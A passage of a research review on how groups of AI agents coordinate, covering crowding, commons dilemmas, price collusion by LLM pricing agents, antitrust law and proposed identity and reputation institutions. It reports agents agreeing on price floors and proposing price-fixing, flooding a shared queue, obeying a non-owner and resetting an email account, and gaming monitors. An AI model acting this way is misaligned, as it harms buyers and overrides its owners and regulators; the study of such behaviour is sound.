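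Knowing how the others think doesn't help much either. An agent that knows the other 29 are exact copies can conclude only that they will probably do whatever it does. That is enough when they all need to make the same choice, such as which side of the road to drive on, but it doesn't help them spread out. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of a Qwen model that had to collect eight objects in ten steps without communicating. If both reached for the same object, neither got it. Copies told to predict each other's next choice were right only about 30 per cent of the time. When the task was to pick the same object, their predictions were right over 90 per cent of the time, but they did even better at the task without predicting. When agents need to spread out, beliefs about each other cannot produce order unless something also distinguishes the agents.

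### Copies that make the same choice

In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. An agent can gain by sending requests more often if the others send them rarely, but no agent gains once they all do it.

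Being able to talk did not always keep agents from making similar choices. Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

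Talking did not help in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma either. All the agents defected at once, and their rewards fell sharply. Each may have been trying to gain by defecting just before the others, but no agent gains if every copy picks the same round.

### A warning about other drivers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested how a public forecast affects agents competing for road space. Fifty agents running GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads once a day for 60 days. A road used by n of the N agents took 20 + 80n/N minutes, so the journey took 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all chose the same road. Each agent saw its own last five journeys and, in most versions, a daily broadcast.

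| Broadcast | Average journey | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost every agent changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes | Smaller swings |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 64 minutes | Close to an even split |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% of agents used the same road |

In the last version, the agents avoided the emptier road because they expected others to rush to it, but the rush never came. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road took 95 minutes, and any agent on it could have cut its own journey to 26 minutes by switching alone. The agents experienced the slow journeys day after day, yet none of the ten groups had left this pattern after 100 days.

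This is some of the best evidence that beliefs about others can decide the outcome. The model, the goal and the roads stayed the same, and one sentence about what other drivers might do added half an hour to the average journey. But the prompt also told every agent to consider how others might react, which may have made the agents unusually sensitive to the warning. The effect also varied between models, with the warning adding only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning, but GPT-6 Luna with its default reasoning got stuck on one road even without the warning.

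Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw yesterday's times or the tip with the warning. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, which kept the group near balance. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes to the agents' 80. The people therefore gained from the agents' mistake, and anyone who had delegated the choice to an agent would have lost time.

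### When smarter agents do worse

Differences between agents don't always help. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents running on very small, old models such as GPT-2 competed for between one and six places. In each round, an agent's model predicted demand from recent attendance, and the agent then came or stayed away. Johnson varied whether the agents ran on different models, whether they learned how far to trust their model's prediction, and whether they joined groups of agents with similar habits.

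Diverse agents that learned overloaded the service least when it had at least four places. With fewer places, overloads were rarest when each agent decided whether to go by flipping a weighted coin, with the odds set so that the average number going matched capacity. With one place, each agent goes one time in seven, which by calculation overloads the service in about 26 per cent of rounds. Agents that learned and formed groups overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds.

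Grouping had opposite effects depending on how scarce places were. In runs with 15 agents, it reduced overload by about 12 percentage points when there was room for 6 and increased it by about 9 points when there was room for 10. The agents tended to split into two opposing groups, which kept them from all going in at once but also left some places unused when places were plentiful.

The title overstates the evidence. The simple agents won partly because Johnson set their coin's odds using the capacity and the number of agents, neither of which the other agents knew. A program outside the models also imposed the grouping rule, so the experiment does not show that agents would form groups by themselves.

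### A stock that can run out

In a commons dilemma, several users draw on a shared stock, such as the fish in a fishery. Each keeps what it takes, but all bear the loss if the stock shrinks. Unlike a crowded road, which is empty again by the next morning, an overused fishery may never recover.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of agents sharing a scarce resource. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fish die out. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely.

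An extra ton caught this month leaves two fewer in the lake next month. If the five agents then restore the stock by each catching 0.4 tons less, the agent that overfished comes out 0.6 tons ahead and the other four lose 0.4 tons each. If each agent takes 12 tons a month, the lake is empty in the third month, and each has caught 32 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught in a year.

The best model of the time, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, and most models never did. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a replication, mostly confirmed that larger models did better. Communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined an established GPT-4o community, the survival rate fell to 33 per cent.

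Communities lasted longer when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The version of the prompt quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also included the exact amount above which harvesting would shrink the stock, so agents didn't have to calculate that limit themselves.

Piatti and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's ability to form beliefs about other agents and how long its communities lasted. This fits the claim that order depends on belief, but more capable models are probably better both at forming such beliefs and at sustaining a community.

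### What newer models achieve

Several newer models can manage a simple commons among equals. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents drew on a shared pool for 12 rounds. Groups running GPT-5, o3 or GPT-4o sustained the pool to the end in all five runs, but groups running o4-mini did so in only two. The agents also earned a share of whatever they left in the pool, which made restraint more attractive than in GovSim.

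Borah then turned one agent into a "king", which moved last and could take everything that remained. GPT-5 groups now failed in every run, while GPT-4o groups still survived in all of them. GPT-5 groups' earlier survival had evidently depended largely on the agents having equal power.

Agents also have trouble when the resource cannot meet everyone's demand. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity running. The copies could not communicate. Groups running GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest rate of renewal, but ran it down when demand was 10 or 20 per cent above that rate, even though they could have used less. Calculations showed that even purely selfish users would have preserved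 the reserve if they had cared enough about later rounds, so shortsightedness explains the failure better than selfishness alone.

Cooperation may also disappear as groups grow. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies under either selfish or group-minded instructions. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of higher earners. In a commons game, groups of 4 ended at 91 per cent on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best, while groups of 64 ended at 15 per cent. A group of 4 sometimes contains only cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them. This almost never happens in a group of 64, so selfish strategies take over.

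Most of these commons experiments used small models or models well behind the best of late 2026. They show that agents with equal power can manage a commons successfully, but they don't establish how the strongest models would handle scarcity or unequal power.

### Punishment, reputation and laws

People often sustain cooperation by punishing those who don't contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60 per cent before its members shared it equally, so if all seven used the same pot, a contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Agents could choose a pot that let members pay one token to give another member one token or take away three.

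Agents running Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in a similar experiment. But people punished 1.7 times for every reward they gave, while Llama agents punished about once for every 17 rewards and GPT-4o agents never punished. Agents running the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4 tokens.

Later results are more mixed on whether reasoning makes models less cooperative. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise their own points in four kinds of social dilemma. The newer models nearly always defected when they played only once, and Gemini 3 Flash did so with or without reasoning. They then added different ways of supporting cooperation to the games. On the scale below, 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates.

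| Addition to the game | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| New partners, with records of their past behaviour | 23–32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator that agents can let decide for them | 70 |
| Binding contracts with payments between agents | 80 |

Reputation worked surprisingly badly. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and telling them about the partner's earlier partners made matters worse. The most similar human study found that people tend to give more when the return comes through others. Reputation can work only if agents respond to it sensibly, so giving them lasting identities may not be enough.

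Researchers often study reputation with the donor game, in which one player gives up resources to help another that cannot help it in return. Helping makes sense only if others later reward the helper. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite work by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which repeated interaction and selection over generations produced various social norms among agents. Tewolde and colleagues' results suggest that such norms do not appear automatically.

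Rules can also determine whether selecting for success helps or harms the group. When Tewolde and colleagues let the more successful models spread, cooperation rose to nearly 100 per cent under repetition, mediation or contracts. In Willis and colleagues' evolutionary experiment, cooperation collapsed in large groups that had none of these.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), communities of five agents governed the GovSim lake by proposing laws as short computer programs and voting on them. Software enforced the laws that passed. Each agent needed 7 tons of fish a month to survive. When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 75 per cent of communities with self-government and 52.5 per cent of those without it, but this difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could eventually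 feed only four agents, nobody starved in 2.5 per cent of communities with self-government and in none of those without it.

The agents often proposed laws to expel a member, but passed only 1.6 per cent of them when a preview named who would be expelled. In a controlled test, the same law won 8 per cent of votes if it removed a named agent at once and 55 per cent if the removal came later. Switching on reasoning raised the survival figure under scarcity to 27.5 per cent, as did giving the group savings. All the successful reasoning groups expelled members, which Rehm did not count as starvation, while all but one of the successful groups with savings kept all five members.

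### Ostrom's conditions and agents that copy themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tend to share. Most of these conditions become harder to meet if the users are AI agents that can copy themselves.

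| Ostrom's condition | Effect of copying |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | The limit on users fails if every copy counts as one |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Demand can multiply faster than the rules change |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | One agent's copies can outvote everyone else |
| Monitoring | Software can log each use, but not always who is behind it |
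| Penalties that rise with repeated offences | A new copy has no record, and a deleted one cannot pay |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Largely unaffected, if someone can speak for all the copies |
| Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | People may have good reason to refuse, as with OpenAI's message board |
| Smaller groups nested within larger ones | Still works if each owner's copies form one group |

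Suppose the five agents in the fishing game agree to split 50 tons equally. One then starts five copies of itself. There are now ten agents with 5 tons each, so the copier and its copies get 30 tons, and the other four lose half their catch. The copier also controls six of the ten votes, which is enough to keep the equal-split rule.

The obvious remedy is to assign the quota, the vote and any penalty to the person or company responsible for the agents, however many copies they run. Starting more copies then brings no extra fish. But this requires knowing who is responsible for each copy, which is often hard to establish. The experiments above fix the number of players, so there is still little evidence on how well Ostrom's conditions would hold when agents can be copied.

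### Diversity, chance or an allocation rule

Some variety among agents reduces crowding. When Ezaki and colleagues warned only 5 of 20 agents and gave the others yesterday's travel times, the average journey took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when they warned nobody and 95 when they warned everyone. About 70 per cent of unwarned agents chose the emptier road, compared with 4 per cent of warned ones. At those rates, warning 30 per cent of agents would be expected to put about half of all agents on the emptier road (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.04). But an operator needs to know how warned and unwarned agents respond, and that can change with the next model. Using several models may also add less variety than expected, because different models often make the same errors.

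Choosing at random needs no messages, but each agent must know roughly how many others there are and how much room there is. It also wastes places. If the 30 agents in the first example each come with probability 1/5 instead of 1/3, the service is too full only about 3 per cent of the time, but on average only six of the ten places are in use. Yuan and colleagues proved that two agents choosing independently from K options with the same probabilities will pick the same one at least 1/K of the time. For two copies collecting eight objects in the minimum of four steps, the chance of avoiding every collision is therefore at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27 per cent.

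Agents may also have reason to come more often than they are supposed to. If the other 29 each come with probability 1/3, an agent that shows up finds room about 48 per cent of the time, so it does best by coming every time if a successful visit helps it clearly more than a failed one hurts it.

An allocation rule can avoid both the waste and the collisions. For example, agents 1 to 10 could come on the first day, 11 to 20 on the second and 21 to 30 on the third. The agents need different labels, but labels alone are not enough. The copies in Yuan and colleagues' study still collided when the only change was to call one "Leader" and the other "Follower". When told to work out which tasks must be shared or divided, and to use the labels to divide them, they completed 99.6 per cent of a wider set of tasks, compared with 71.1 per cent for copies that tried to predict each other.

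An allocation rule is therefore the best solution when somebody can assign places reliably, and random choice is a useful fallback. In the crowding problem, the rule largely enforces itself, because an eleventh agent that comes out of turn finds the service too full. In a fishery, an agent with a quota of 10 tons still gains by taking 11, so the rule also needs monitoring and penalties. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols. In Anthropic's job queue, a fixed share of slots for each owner would have made it pointless to ask 30 times a second.

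## Pricing agents that collude

Restraint among agents that fish the same lake benefits everyone, but agents that sell the same product show restraint by keeping prices high, which makes buyers pay more.

### When high prices last

Suppose three sellers offer an identical product at the same cost, and every buyer goes to the cheapest. If all three charge the same high price, they share a total profit of 12 per round, or 4 each. A seller that charges a penny less takes nearly all 12. If there is only one round, the sellers therefore undercut one another until the price reaches cost and nobody makes a profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

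Repeated rounds can change this. Suppose each seller keeps the high price as long as everyone else does, but sets its price at cost forever after anyone undercuts. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on the next round, so that at δ = 0.9 a profit of 10 next round is worth 9 now. Keeping the high price is worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + …, which adds up to 4/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 12 once and nothing afterwards. Sellers therefore keep the high price if 4/(1 − δ) is at least 12, or δ ≥ 2/3.

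With n sellers, each gets 1/n of the profit, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers and 7/8 for eight. Software that sets a new price every hour has little reason to discount the next hour's profit, so it should easily meet either threshold.

The calculation assumes that each seller believes its rivals will retaliate. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens if rivals might not notice an undercut. For identical products, the formula becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + ρ), where ρ is the chance that an undercut brings retaliation. With three sellers and δ = 0.75, a seller that thinks retaliation is certain keeps its price high. If it puts the chance at one half, the threshold rises to 0.8 and it undercuts. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so order here depends on what the seller believes about its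 rivals.

Pricing at cost is also stable, because a seller that expects the others to do the same gains nothing by charging more. The theory shows that high prices can last, but only experiments can show whether agents will reach them.

### Price floors by the third round

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents watched a public listings board and matched one another's prices to the penny.

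The matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than the agreement. Competing sellers with equal costs also end up at equal prices, and Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above wholesale. Similar agents may also choose the same price independently, much as they all defected at once in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a broader business simulation by the company Andon Labs in which an agent also proposed price-fixing. Claude Opus 4.6, running a vending business, suggested common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

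### From learning algorithms to language models

Concern about such behaviour is older than language-model agents. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello studied sellers that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that tracks how profitable each price has been in each situation. Two such sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting too, and both then returned to the high price. Other economists suspected that some such results arose because the algorithms had not tried enough prices. Q-learning also needs a long and costly training period, so it was unclear whether real firms would use it.

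Language models can collude without such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Their products differed slightly, so slightly undercutting the rival did not win every customer. Each unit cost 1, the competitive price was 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92. The agents saw past prices and their own sales, and could leave themselves notes for the next round. Nobody told them to collude or told them that their rival was a computer.

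Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts tested. One prompt included a warning not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and it brought joint profits close to the monopoly level. The other included a reminder that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor, and prices were lower, at about 1.69. Agents given the first prompt also answered correctly when asked about this fact, so the prompt evidently changed what they paid attention to.

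Fish and colleagues then tested whether fear of a price war was part of the cause. They rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, whereas a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. This is direct evidence that an agent's expectations of a rival affect its price, although the effect is only about 4 per cent of the monopoly markup.

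The behaviour persisted in a much newer model. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, the average price was 1.79.

Agents can also divide a market instead of fixing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two firms chose how much to make of two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply. They soon specialised. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) describe the typical split as about 80 units to 5 in each product.

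Buyers may not have lost from this. In that market, the price is 100 minus half the total output. Under ordinary competition, the firms would have made about 47 and 27 units, and the price would have been about 63. At outputs of 80 and 5 units, the price is 57.50. Evidence that firms divided a market is therefore not enough to show harm, and a study also has to measure what buyers pay.

### What the agents can see

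The same model can collude or compete depending on how a firm sets it up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical products, a setting where standard learning algorithms mostly end up charging close to cost. Language-model agents that chose a price every round and saw the full record of rivals' prices could keep prices high. Agents that updated their pricing plan only every 25 rounds, using a summary of past results, moved towards cost when they faced copies of themselves.

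This supports the idea that order depends on what agents can observe about each other. But the two designs also differed in how often the agents decided and in whether they named one price or a range of probabilities, and these differences could also have affected the result.

Keppo and colleagues varied only the price information available to two agents running a DeepSeek model. The agents settled 22 per cent above the competitive price when both could see the other's past prices, but only 7 per cent above it when one of them could not. The agent without the data kept its price steady and did not respond to its rival's attempts to raise prices, so the rival undercut it.

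Prices in the same experiments depended on how patient the agents were. Two agents told to care only about the current round charged the competitive price, as the theory predicts. When Fish and colleagues gave a vaguer instruction, telling agents that earlier profits were preferable, prices barely changed and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

### Is collusion fragile?

Laboratory markets usually contain two copies of one model with the same prompt. Keppo and colleagues argue that real markets are more varied, which makes collusion fragile. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one cut the price rise from 22 to 10 per cent. An agent facing a Q-learning program never reached a stable high price. Adding sellers also seemed to lower prices, which were 11 per cent above the competitive level with four sellers and 3 per cent above it with five.

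The last two figures understate the collusion. Keppo and colleagues compared every market with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls when there are more sellers. The collusion looks stronger when each market is compared with its own competitive price, calculated from their demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Difference |
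|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a stable price, but buyers still paid about 15 per cent too much. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and they also kept prices above the competitive level.

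Mixing models does not reliably reduce collusion either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers using small models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is the monopoly profit, four Claude agents scored 79, four Gemini agents scored 72, and two of each scored 92. A market with one agent from each developer scored only 2, but Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed and single-model markets.

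Profit can also be a poor guide to what buyers pay. Four GPT agents charged an average of 2.62, above the monopoly price of 2.05. This drove customers away and left the agents with a profit score of −15, which on its own would suggest fierce competition.

Lee's results also complicate the theory. Once prices had settled, Claude and Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five, so high prices lasted without much punishment. The agents may have wrongly expected retaliation and so seldom undercut each other, or they may have kept repeating a price that worked. Only the first explanation supports the claim that beliefs about others maintain the order.

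The objection is partly right, because differences in patience, information and type of algorithm often reduce collusion. But a regulator can't count on a market having the right differences, and buyers may still overpay even in a market that has them. Real agents may also be able to talk to each other, which most of these experiments didn't allow.

### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field study concerns German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

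The economists did not know which stations had the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. Stations might adopt software because local conditions are changing, which would affect margins anyway, so they used adoption across a station's brand to predict adoption at that station. A decision at headquarters is less likely to reflect one station's local conditions. The comparison is fairly convincing, but it depends on having dated adoption correctly, and the software was not a language model.

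There is no comparable evidence for language-model agents. Keppo and colleagues say that these agents have been used in pricing too recently to have produced large-scale public data. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This faster growth does not establish collusion, because software can raise markups by predicting demand better.

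### What the law counts as an agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law similarly bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A shopkeeper who sees a rival's price and independently decides to match it breaks neither rule. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that plaintiffs suing under section 1 must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct. This is partly because a court can hardly order a seller to ignore what its competitors charge.

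In one of Anthropic's two games, the agents exchanged messages about minimum prices that would be strong evidence of illegal collusion if people had written them. In the other, the agents matched prices to the penny on a public board, which looks like lawful parallel conduct, although buyers might lose just as much.

Even the messages can leave it unclear who agreed to collude. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* argues that it may be impossible to attribute intent to an agent in the traditional sense, and hard to tell explicit from tacit collusion. The owners may have meant no harm, and may even have been reassured by the model. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said no. Identifying the seller that raised the price may not help much either, because in Lee's mixed markets the Gemini agents led prices up but earned less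 than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that charged slightly less.

Recent law mostly deals with sellers that share software or data:

- In August 2025 a US appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that hotels' separate licences for the same pricing software did not in themselves restrain trade under section 1.
- The US Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, restricts its use of competitors' private data.
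- A New York law of 2025 bars landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them.
- A California law in force since January 2026 covers any "common pricing algorithm" that uses competitors' data, but a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

None of these clearly applies to separate agents that only read each other's public prices. Keppo and colleagues point out that the experiment in which one agent lacked its rival's price history somewhat supports restricting data. But a restriction on private data would not have affected Anthropic's public listings board.

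Enforcers have signalled that owners remain responsible for their pricing agents. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Rules, warnings and fines

Telling agents not to collude is the simplest remedy, but its results vary widely. When Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction for GPT-5-mini, the price charged by two patient agents fell from 57 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it, close to cost. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no reliable improvement from a written ban in the market-division game. Firms also have little reason to add an instruction that lowers their profits, and an outsider would struggle to verify that they had added it.

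Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three remedies using two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents and the prompt that produced the highest prices in Fish and colleagues' study. On the price scale, 0 is the competitive price and 100 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price on the scale | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | 24 | 6 of 7 |
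| A deduction from profit that grows with overcharging | 8 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices near the old competitive price | −37 | 0 of 7 |

The agents did not know the formula for the deduction and saw only their reduced profits. Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. A penalty can therefore work without the agents expecting it, by making high prices less profitable. This favours incentives over beliefs as the explanation. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but a regulator cannot easily create a new competitor. The ranking is tentative because it rests on seven runs per condition and a single model.

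Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conducted a larger test of monitoring, with 90 runs for each set of rules. They paired agents using the same or different models, chosen from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that used no language model checked public data for signs that the firms were dividing up the products. It first issued warnings, then fined firms 35, 75 or 100 per cent of their profit for the round, and could finally suspend them. Firms that changed their behaviour could earn credits against their fines. Severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent.

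That is a large effect, and achieving it did not require knowing what the agents were thinking. But the researchers measured collusion by how far firms specialised and how concentrated each market became, and the program penalised the same things, so the agents may have learned to avoid those particular signs. As the 80–5 split shows, the measure can also count an outcome as severe collusion when buyers pay less.

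*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a study in which the most collusive model openly stated its cooperative aims, but the model whose written reasoning most faithfully reflected its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level. An inspector who read only the agents' reasoning could miss the second model, so someone also has to check the prices.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), agents acted as buyers and sellers, and the sellers could message one another each round. Regulatory oversight made the sellers less likely to collude. Pressure from an authority figure made them more likely to, and they tended to put satisfying that authority ahead of evading the regulator. An owner who demands higher profits could therefore undo some of the effect of oversight.

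*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) draws on methods people use against cartels, such as leniency, which spares the first member to confess. Leniency works on people because each conspirator fears that another will confess first. For leniency to work on AI agents, they would need something to lose and a reason to expect betrayal. Copies of one model that reason alike might all confess or all stay silent.

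## Proposed institutions for AI agents

A fine for price-fixing deters an agent only if somebody has to pay it. An owner can easily delete an agent and restart it under another name, so most proposed institutions for agents need some way to identify an agent's owner.

Institutions can change what agents believe about one another, what they gain from their actions, or what they can do. A record of past deals mainly changes beliefs. A deposit that agents lose if they cheat changes incentives, and a sandbox without internet access removes options. The claim that order depends on how agents form beliefs is mostly about the first kind of change, so it has less bearing on proposals that rely on the other two.

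### Who is behind an agent

Agents often have no reliable way to check who is giving them orders. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts and could run programs. They found ways to impersonate others and got agents to obey people who did not own them. One researcher told an agent called Ash a secret, then pressed it to delete the email about the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole email account and lost access to its mail.

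In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that every agent should have an unforgeable identifier, linked to its owner's verified legal identity, before it may enter a market. Any agents it creates would inherit the link. In the home network case that Arbel and colleagues imagine, the FBI could have used such a link to trace the vanished Qwen agents to an owner. But the scheme works only where services turn away unregistered agents, and an old wiki that anyone can edit would not turn them away.

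Identifiers would also help agents decide what to believe. Bara proved that it is impossible to tell from reports alone whether ten agents are ten sources or one. A visible link from each agent to its owner would show whether all ten belong to one company. The record would also have to name each agent's model, because agents from different companies may run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

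Standards for AI agents are at an early stage. According to Shapira and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, whose priorities include identity, authorisation and security. Developers have already built some of the infrastructure. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) lists Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents find and message one another, and the Agent Network Protocol, which uses identifiers that no central registry controls.

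Agents need to know both who sent a request and whether that sender is allowed to make it. A signature could have shown Ash that the request did not come from its owner, but Ash also needed a rule that only its owner could approve a reset. The agents on OpenAI's message board invented their own signatures, but they too lacked rules about what each sender could request.

### When a new name pays

A reputation score tells agents what to expect from a partner and gives that partner a reason to behave, so it works on both beliefs and incentives. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, give a detailed design. After each task, an agent's score r, which lies between 0 and 1, becomes

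λr + (1 − λ)s

Here s is the rating for the latest task, and λ sets how slowly the score r changes. Newcomers start at 0.5. An agent's pay is its base fee times (0.75 + 0.5r), so an agent with the best score earns two-thirds more than one with the worst.

Suppose the base fee is 100, λ is 0.9, and cheating has lowered an agent's score to 0.2. Its next task pays 85 under the old name and 100 under a new one. If it does equally good work under either name, this difference of 15 shrinks by a tenth with each further task and adds up to 15/(1 − 0.9) = 150. The agent therefore gains by abandoning the old name if a new one costs less than 150.

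The agent also wins more work under a new name, because AgentCity weights quality at 0.6 and price at 0.4 when it compares bids. Under its old name, with a score of 0.2, the agent would have to undercut an equally suitable newcomer by 45 per cent of the task's budget.

If new names are free, they also limit what an agent can lose by cheating. An agent with a score of 0.9 that cheats and starts again at 0.5 gives up 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 in future pay, however much damage it did, so a single fraud worth more than 200 is profitable.

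Starting newcomers at 0 would remove the reward for changing names, but every honest newcomer would earn 250 less over time than if it started at 0.5. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick described this trade-off for online markets in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). AgentCity requires a deposit at registration, which makes names more expensive. But if an agent can withdraw its deposit when it leaves, it can use the same money to register under a new name.

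A better solution is to attach the record to whoever runs the agent. Törnberg argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) that accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations because agents are easy to copy and replace. To escape a bad record, an owner would then need a new legal identity, perhaps another registered company. Even an accurate record may achieve little if agents misread it, as they did in Tewolde and colleagues' games.

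### Markets with built-in brakes

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI agents will develop their own economy by accident, with few barriers between it and the human one. It warns that a crash among agents could then spread to the human economy, and cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have caused. One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. But no single firm or government decides how open the agent economy is, so firms and governments would have to cooperate to build such barriers.

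They also consider how agents should share scarce resources such as computing power. Drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, they suggest giving every user's agent the same budget and letting the agents bid for these resources. The result would be fair if no user preferred another's purchases and leftover money to their own. They acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly, and that the auction leaves out people who have no agent.

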